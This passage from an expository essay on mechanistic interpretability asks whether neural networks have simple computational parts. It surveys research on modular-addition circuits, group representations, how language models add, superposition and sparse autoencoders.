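The result helps to explain why deep networks can represent complicated functions. A network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ parameters to approximate a compositionally sparse function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\epsilon$. A deep network whose connections follow the function's structure needs on the order of $d\epsilon^{-2}$. With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, these formulas give $10^{100}$ and 10,000 parameters, respectively.

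However, the theorem gives almost no support for atoms, because the only simple parts it guarantees are logic gates. The cryptographic function SHA-256 is compositionally sparse, since it consists of simple operations on bits. But its designers arranged those operations so that the whole would have no exploitable pattern, and understanding every gate doesn't give a shorter account of what the function does. A network trained on photographs is more promising, but because of its data rather than the theorem. The world contains recurring objects such as trees and cars, and a network that predicts well is likely to reflect them.

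Even if small parts exist, training may not find them. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which implies that if one-way functions exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Some functions are easier to learn, including "staircase" functions such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. Each term after the first multiplies the previous term by one new variable, and researchers have proved that a form of gradient descent can learn the terms in order.

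A network's architecture can also encourage simple parts. A convolutional network combines only a small patch of its input at each step, so its connections are sparse by design. This may be one reason InceptionV1's curve circuit was so tidy. Transformers have no such restriction, and Danhofer and colleagues can only suggest that attention and next-token prediction encourage something similar. They leave open whether gradient descent alone finds the sparse parts of a function, and which decomposition a network learns when several are possible.

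### Learning as a search for programs

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) hypothesizes that deep learning works because it searches, in effect, for simple programs that explain the data. The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, but Furman suggests that gradient descent achieves something similar by a different method that needs much less computation.

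His direct evidence is the circuits researchers have already found, including those in InceptionV1 and in a small network that learned modular addition. His indirect evidence is how networks generalise. An image classifier trained on correct labels can do well on new photographs, but the same classifier can also memorise a training set with random labels. Its capacity is the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain why it generalises when the labels are correct. A preference for simple programs would explain it, because a fairly simple program can fit the correct labels but not the random ones.

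Furman himself raises a difficulty that bears directly on atoms. Programs are discrete, while a network's weights are continuous. Suppose one setting of the weights implements a program with a certain subroutine and another implements a program without it. Moving the weights smoothly from the first setting to the second changes the network's behaviour smoothly, with no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. Furman thinks singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, may eventually resolve this, but he does not yet have a formal definition of the programs that networks are supposed to learn.

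He also argues that messy networks are not evidence against his hypothesis. A neuroscientist who probed a games console's transistors one at a time would also find a mess, even though the console runs programs. This is a fair warning about looking at the wrong level. But it also means that interpretability research can do little to refute the hypothesis, since a clean circuit counts in its favour and a messy one doesn't count against it.

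Readers of the essay raised more specific objections. One described a task in which a network must classify $k$ simple images and report the XOR of the answers. The network learned the task only up to about $k = 4$ without training signals for the individual images, and up to about $k = 20$ with them. A compact solution existed in both cases. Furman agreed that gradient descent can miss short programs and gave a stronger example, cryptographic pseudorandom functions, which a large enough network can implement but training will essentially never find. So training does not simply find the shortest program that fits the data.

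Another commenter pointed out that all networks of a given architecture have descriptions of the same length, and proposed that training favours simple functions rather than short programs. Furman replied that there is a level between functions and programs, because two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms, and further training will then change them differently. The circuits programme depends on his being right, since a lookup table and an algorithm can give identical answers but only the algorithm has parts worth finding. The commenter also noted that architecture and data augmentation affect how well networks generalise, which a universal preference for simplicity would not predict.

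The most useful comment on the question of atoms came from someone with a doctorate from a program synthesis lab, who had at first found the thesis almost obvious. He expected networks to resemble organisms or artificially evolved programs, modular in many ways but "with a lot of crazy coupling and fragility". He also expected them to reach fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. Such a network would have recognisable parts but still fail the test of regular combination, because the parts would interact in ways that descriptions of each part alone would miss.

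### Skills learned one at a time

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different kind of unit in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They noted that as a language model grows, its average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. They suggested that a model's knowledge comes in discrete skills, or quanta, which it learns in order of how often they are useful.

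If the $k$-th most useful skill matters on a share of the data proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then a model that has learned the first $n$ skills still performs badly on a share of about

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

up to a constant. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law in the size of the model, as observed. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure, consisting of many separate parity problems that came up with different frequencies. The network learned each problem abruptly, and the average over all of them was a smooth curve.

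The evidence is weaker for real language models. The researchers grouped predictions by how similarly they would change the model's weights, and found clusters that looked like skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. But many other theories predict power laws, and a cluster of similar predictions may not correspond to a single mechanism.

A skill can also be a discrete unit of learning without being a separate piece of the network. In 2025 work on building narrow AI systems, Michaud and two colleagues found that skills are often not perfectly localised in any set of components that they could keep while deleting the rest. They also found that some narrow skills are much easier to learn after the simpler skills they depend on. Both results are consistent with skills sharing parts of the network, so the quanta of the 2023 model are at best candidates for atoms of learning.

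### The objection from gradual change

When *Zoom In* appeared in 2020, one reader doubted that networks compute in separate steps, because of the success of residual networks, in which each layer adds an adjustment to a running vector. With many layers each making a small adjustment, the process looks more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a sequence of decisions. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so its circuits don't address this objection.

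Induction heads are a better answer, because transformers are residual networks. The previous-token head and the induction head both add to a shared vector, and each addition has a definite function. The total can therefore change gradually even when the contributions to it are distinct. The objection is still serious for behaviour that many layers refine a little at a time, because each component's contribution might be too small and too dependent on the others to be usefully described on its own.

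### Parts that nobody can read

Even if all four arguments succeeded, the parts might not help a human reader. In Krohn–Rhodes theory, "simple" means only that a group does not factor. The Monster, the largest of the exceptional simple groups, has about $8 \times 10^{53}$ elements, and an automaton built on it would count as a single atom. The logic gates that compositional sparsity guarantees are each trivial to understand, but there are far too many of them. A program found by gradient descent could be short for a network with billions of weights and still use intermediate quantities for which people have no concept.

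The quantization model gives a rough estimate that a researcher must understand $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many skills to halve the share of the data that those skills fail to cover. Early measurements of language models suggested that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.1, which makes this factor 1,024. A researcher who understood a thousand skills would therefore need to understand about a million to halve the share that remained.

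## Do trained networks use algebraically simple parts?

Theory does not settle whether trained networks contain simple parts, so researchers have looked for them in networks small enough to analyse completely. The clearest success is with modular addition, where two numbers are added and only the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$ is kept. A twelve-hour clock adds modulo 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

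### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

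The trained network places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, which the attention heads and the MLP do with a school identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

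A similar identity gives the sine. The last weights compare the result with every possible answer $c$ and give it a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only after a whole number of turns. When $p$ is prime, that happens only for the correct answer.

Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$. The sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2.

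| Answer $c$ | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Score at frequency 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Each frequency has different near misses, so they cancel when the scores are added together. The network that adds modulo 113 relied on only five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

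The evidence for this account is unusually complete. If it is right, the weights from the MLP neurons to the scores should use only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Those ten directions reproduce the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The predicted functions of $a+b$ explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. The score formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Keeping only those five cut its loss by 70%, so the rest of the activity was mostly noise that the algorithm worked despite.

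In this transformer, the atom is a frequency rather than a single neuron. About 85% of the neurons each mostly follow one frequency, but computing the cosine and sine of the sum takes a cluster of them, 44 for frequency 14. Each cluster has a one-line formula, and its output is added to those of the other clusters. The network depends on each cluster. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, and confirms by editing the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies.

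### From memorising to computing

Knowing the algorithm also helped explain a delayed jump in accuracy, which researchers call grokking. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues tracked memorisation and the rotation algorithm separately. They measured the loss with only the five key frequencies, and the training loss without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the rotation algorithm, although its answers to unfamiliar pairs hardly improved. Weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped even though the underlying mechanism had changed gradually.

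Even here, simple parts were not inevitable. The network first learned a solution with no algebra in it, and it never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

### Irreducible representations

Group theory explains why the circles appear. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo $p$ form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, with the rule of doing one rearrangement after another.

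A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller independent blocks. Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreducible ones in only one way, so irreducible representations are atoms in a strict mathematical sense. For modular addition, each frequency gives an irreducible representation that represents each number as a rotation of a plane.

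Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm to any finite group. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \operatorname{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what the product becomes when $c = ab$. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is the modular addition score again, doubled.

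Their main example was $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five objects. It has six nontrivial irreducible representations. The smallest is the sign, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation uses four-by-four matrices. Multiplying it by the sign gives a different four-dimensional representation, and the remaining three have five, five and six dimensions.

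In a network with 128 hidden neurons, seven neurons handled the sign representation, 119 handled the standard representation, and two never fired. The trace formula for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and removing the remaining variance did not hurt performance. Removing the part of the activations that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

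The researchers then trained 50 such networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Most learned the sign and standard representations. The signed version of the standard and the two five-dimensional representations were less common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The possible parts were therefore known in advance from mathematics, but the random starting weights affected which ones a network used.

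### Matrices or cosets?

This account is weakest on the multiplication. A ReLU neuron adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, and Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how a layer of these neurons multiplies two four-by-four matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it does not multiply matrices.

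They found neurons that test for membership of a coset, which is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one. In $S_5$, the rearrangements that send object 5 to position 1 form a coset. Suppose a neuron tests whether two rearrangements, applied one after the other, send object 5 to position 1. The first moves object 5 to some position, and the second must then move whatever is in that position to position 1. We can number the five possible intermediate positions −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The neuron takes the number of the position where the first rearrangement puts object 5 and subtracts the number of the position whose contents the second moves to position 1. The result is zero exactly when the two positions match.

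A neuron that fires rules out a coset. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so other neurons compute the same difference with the opposite sign. With 25 combinations of object and position, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

Almost all the neurons in 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$ fitted this pattern for some subgroup. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the $S_5$ networks. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which does not set negative totals to zero. This should help if the coset account is right, and the average loss fell from two millionths to less than a trillionth.

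The network's outputs cannot settle the dispute, because a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that look as if it had multiplied matrices and taken a trace. The scores look this way because the number of objects that two rearrangements send to the same position is always one more than the trace of the standard representation. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication inside the network, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

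Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. For each representation, the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For the standard representation of $S_5$ these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and for $S_4$ they can be the corners of a tetrahedron. If $\mathcal{B}$ is such a set, each neuron uses a pair of vectors $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b}'$ from it and computes

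$$\max\big(0,\; \mathbf{b}^\top\rho(x)\,\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}^\top\rho(y)\,\mathbf{b}'\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two inputs and $\mathbf{a}$ is a fixed vector shared by all the pairs. This is why each neuron belongs to one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and takes constant values on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

The formula also explains why networks tend to learn the standard representation rather than its signed version, which has the same dimension. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the signed version. A circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the signed version.

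The explanation is still incomplete. Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on accuracy for 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of them but zero for about half, and many of the networks with a zero bound departed from the formula. The coset account on its own gave no useful bound for any network. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network where the coset account could not hold and got results in the same direction, so those experiments were weaker evidence for the account than they had seemed.

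The idea that a layer multiplies whole matrices has the least support. Irreducible representations are still useful for sorting neurons into groups, and cosets are part of the explanation of what each neuron does. But it took three teams to learn this much, even though the network had only 128 neurons, mathematicians fully understand the task, and every possible input could be tested.

### Clocks and pizzas

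A similar dispute arose over modular addition. The rotation algorithm has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention can do this because it multiplies values by attention shares. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 with either ordinary attention or a fixed, uniform attention pattern. The network with fixed attention still put numbers on circles, but it averaged the points for the two inputs instead of adding their angles. The paper calls the rotation method the clock and the averaging method the pizza, because the averages lie inside the circle like toppings.

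The midpoint of the two points, $\mathbf{m}$, is

$$\mathbf{m} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Its direction from the centre gives half the angle for $a+b$, apart from a possible half turn. The network can double that angle using absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value. The resulting score for $c$ is approximately

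$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which gives no information about the sum. Using several frequencies makes up for this. In the earlier example with $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 6$, the correct answer scores only 0.22 at frequency 1, but 0.90 and 0.62 at the other two. Its total is about 1.75, while no wrong answer totals more than 0.22.

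The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores for the three main circles of the network with fixed attention, and the clock formula explained about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention gradually, networks switched fairly sharply between the two behaviours. But the clean account of modular addition comes from a selected group of networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met their strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was at most 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out what they computed.

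*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no useful factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of values that lie close together on its circle. The sets for several frequencies overlap only at the correct answer.

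They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p = 113$, their theorem implies at least a 50% chance that five randomly chosen frequencies score the correct answer more than 0.85 above every other answer, where the maximum score is 5. Their experiments with much larger moduli showed the same slow growth.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, makes the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. The team downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and looked at the inputs to the neurons for one frequency. In both networks these inputs formed a flat disc, as averaging predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Across hundreds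 of newly trained networks, those with one kind of attention were also nearly indistinguishable from those with the other.

This is good evidence that attention does not carry out the rotation by itself. The networks may still differ in ways that matter, because Zhong and colleagues had measured a large difference in how much the outputs depended on $a-b$. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the description includes, though the frequencies appear in every version.

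### Why training finds these solutions

Other solutions exist, including some that fit all the data without using clean frequencies. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a simplified network, the single-frequency solutions have the largest possible margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of any wrong answer, on the worst input. Scaling up all the weights can also increase the margin, so they held the overall size of the weights fixed.

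The network has no biases and one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, which square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. It trains on every pair. In any solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron. The example with $p = 7$ shows why using every frequency helps. With this measure of weight size, splitting a fixed total evenly among the three frequencies divides each one's contribution to the scores by three. The margin is then $3.5/3$, or about 1.17, compared with 0.38 if one frequency gets the whole total. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for groups with real representations, including groups of rearrangements, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies.

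The theorem describes the best solutions, which gradient descent may not find. It relies on an earlier result that these solutions approach the largest margin as regularisation shrinks to zero. The theorem also does not fit the transformer that used five of its 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks with fixed inputs do learn all the frequencies, but that adding layers or letting the network learn its own embeddings sharply reduces the number.

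*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) proves that training leads each neuron to use a single non-trivial irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. For any finite group, this happens with probability one over the random starting weights. This network, too, squares its inputs and trains on the complete table of combinations. The proof covers gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps and relies on an approximation that holds while the scores are small.

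They also proved that the matrix of coefficients for the surviving representation shrinks to rank one. A neuron then depends on an input $g$ only through $\mathbf{u}^\top\rho(g)\mathbf{v}$, a single number computed from the matrix $\rho(g)$. This result matches the form that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks and is further evidence against the idea that neurons store whole matrices.

He and colleagues explain how the neurons work together more completely for groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, than for other groups. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency with the best start suppresses the others exponentially fast. Across the neurons, the winning frequencies are spread evenly over the possible ones, and a majority vote then gives the right answer. Because the network trains on every input, the theorem cannot explain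 why, in grokking, a network does well on pairs it was not trained on.

### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something like the clock in language models, although these models learn arithmetic from general text and ordinary addition does not wrap round. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each model's activations for a number lay close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line records the number's rough size, and the circle with period 10 records its last digit.

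They replaced a model's activation for a number with the nearest point on the fitted helix, and found that this preserved much of the activation's effect on the answer. They proposed that the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, but did not establish exactly how, the step that was so difficult to work out in the smaller networks.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and found that about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer did most of the arithmetic. Each neuron followed a rule of thumb, such as firing when the result falls in a certain range or matches a pattern of digits. One neuron in layer 30 fitted two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for the pattern "005". It raised the scores of "5", "005"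 and "05", but also those of "948" and "891". Removing neurons whose rules applied to a sum reduced the model's accuracy more than removing other neurons. The researchers called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules together favour the correct answer.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, using a graph of how learned features influenced one another. One path estimated the size of the result. Another used a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 to get a last digit of 5. If the sum is between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means it must be 95. The same feature was active in quite different text, such as a citation where the model had to calculate the year of a journal volume. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer gave the school method of carrying the one.

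| | *Language Models Use Trigonometry* | *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | *Circuit Tracing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Position on a helix | Single neuron | Learned feature |
| How sums work | Combining helices | Many overlapping rules | Rough size plus a last-digit lookup |
| Main test | Replacing activations with the fitted helix | Removing neurons by type of rule | Tracing and altering features on particular sums |

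These accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for every result ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so its activity is also a sum of waves with periods of ten or a simple fraction of ten. A neuron that fires over a wide range of results looks like a slow wave or part of a line. A lookup table for last digits would also produce circles in the activations, so finding circles does not show that a model rotates anything. The accounts do differ over how the model gets from the inputs to the answer, and on that question the evidence for lookups and overlapping rules is more direct than the evidence for trigonometric identities. All of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier.

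### Beyond algebraic tasks

Clean algebra is harder to find after even a small change to the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studies other modular operations and notes that exact analysis would be difficult because some have no known formula to look for. In modular multiplication, the weights lean towards either cosines or sines, whereas in addition they concentrate on a few frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studies sums of two to five numbers and reports that grokking weakens as the number of inputs grows.

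The theorems suggest that the successful cases have three things in common: the task has an exact symmetry, the training data cover it evenly, and the most efficient solution respects it. Parts of other tasks can meet these conditions approximately. The last digits of numbers repeat every ten, and a curve can appear at any angle in a photograph, so it makes sense that language models represent digits on circles and that InceptionV1 has rotated copies of one curve detector.

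Some tasks are only partly symmetric. In 36 + 59, the last digit follows a modular rule, but the model combines it with a rough estimate of the sum's size, which has no such structure. Much of what a language model learns has even less symmetry. For example, no group operation connects France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Representation theory therefore can't suggest which parts might store such facts, and researchers have to look for them without knowing their form in advance.

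## Are the parts directions spread across many neurons?

Researchers looking for parts of unknown form still have to assume something about where to look. From about 2022 until 2025, most assumed that each part was a direction in a layer's activations, usually spread across many neurons. They had tried single neurons first, with little success in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked why so few neurons in language models matched clean features when so many in the image model InceptionV1 did.

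Their answer was superposition, which *Zoom In* had already proposed as the reason for polysemantic neurons. In earlier work on word vectors, Arora and colleagues had suggested a similar idea, that the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its senses, and later that such vectors contain many sparse "atoms of discourse". Geometry makes the idea plausible. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer could give each feature one of these directions, though the features would interfere with each other somewhat.

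### Two features in one dimension

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of $n$ features, $x$, into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the list:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\max(0, h)$ and $\max(0, -h)$.

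| Features $(x_1, x_2)$ | Stored number $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

When only one feature is on, the model recovers it exactly. When both are on, they cancel, and the output is the same as when neither is on. The ReLU is essential, because without it the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1). A purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

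Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose the features are equally important, and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A model that stores only the first feature loses the second whenever it is active, for an average squared error of $p/3$. The model in the table makes mistakes only when both features are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the average squared error is $p^2/3$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, superposition cuts the error by a factor of 100. If both are always active, the two errors are equal. But the model that stores one feature can reduce its error by using its bias to output the average value of the other, and it then has a lower error than the model in the table whenever $p$ is above 4/7.

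### When superposition appears

Elhage and colleagues trained such models to see whether gradient descent finds these solutions. In one experiment, 20 features of steadily falling importance had to fit into five dimensions. A linear model always kept only the five most important features. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it stored more of them. The less important features began to share dimensions first, often in opposite pairs like those in the table.

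The researchers trained models with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity and the second feature's relative importance, with ten models at each setting. The second feature was ignored, shared the dimension or replaced the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and matched a calculation of which solution had the lowest loss. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average feature took up exactly half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity. At other levels of sparsity, features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a quirk of the toy model.

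In a further experiment, the hidden layer had a ReLU, giving it real neurons. Individual neurons then represented single features when the features were common and mixtures when they were rare, and one network could contain both kinds. This would explain why the evidence from real networks is so mixed. It also fits the idea that language models rely on superposition more heavily, since much of the information they store is rarely needed. For example, a person with a modest public profile may be mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

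This is the best argument for directions as parts, but it applies only if the data is made of sparse features. The experimenters generated their data from such features, so their results don't establish whether text is made of them too. At the time, the main evidence from real models was that they contain polysemantic neurons, which superposition would produce. Critics attacked the hypothesis directly in 2026.

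### Computing in superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks can calculate with features in shared dimensions, not just store them there, by training networks to output the absolute value of each input. The exact method, $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Given 100 sparse features and 40 neurons, the networks learned to approximate the function for more than 40 features.

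Elhage and colleagues found one trick in the weights that uses a neuron computing $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2)$, with output weights of ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second. When $x_2 = -1$, the neuron contributes the correct 1 to the second output and a harmless ¼ to the first. When $x_1 = 1$, it contributes the correct 1 to the first output but an incorrect 4 to the second. Another neuron therefore pushes the second output down whenever $x_1$ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks.

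Hänni, Mendel and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of this idea in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ on-or-off features. In their construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features and outputs their sum minus one, or zero if that is negative, so it fires only when at least two of its features are on. A later layer computes whether features $i$ and $j$ are both on by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other active features sometimes disturb the average, but rarely if few are on at once. The number of neurons needed grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$, while the number of pairs grows roughly as $m^2$ (1,000 features have 499,500 pairs).

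The construction proves that such networks exist, but it is less clear that training finds them. A toy network described in 2025 appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but other researchers argued later that year that its advantage came from noise in the task and disappeared when they removed the noise. If large models compute this way, each neuron carries out parts of many calculations, so its formula alone doesn't explain any of them.

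### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores sparse features along unknown directions, a researcher can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

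Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The reconstruction term trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the activation from its features, and the sparsity term trains it to use few of them at a time. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, and researchers work out what each one means afterwards from the texts that activate it.

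On the two-feature toy model, an SAE could learn the directions +1 and −1. It would decompose $h = 0.7$ into 0.7 of the first feature and $h = -0.4$ into 0.4 of the second. When both features are fully on, $h$ is zero and no dictionary can recover them.

The sparsity term also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. For a single direction of length one with true strength $h$, the loss $(h - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = h - \lambda/2$. Later designs avoid this error by keeping only the $K$ largest activations or only those above a learned threshold.

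Two groups showed in 2023 that the method worked on language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Cunningham and colleagues independently reported similar results. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. A few weeks later, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Barez and colleagues say the method reached the scale of billions of parameters in mid-2024.

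After these results, many researchers believed they had found the units the field had been missing, because the features had recognisable meanings and changing them changed what a model wrote. But an SAE only describes what a layer contains at one moment, not how the network calculated those contents or what it does with them next.

### From contents to computation

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) why SAE features are hard to use in circuit analysis. Each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To trace one feature to another through an MLP layer, researchers must therefore either follow thousands of neurons or accept an approximation that may hold on only one input.

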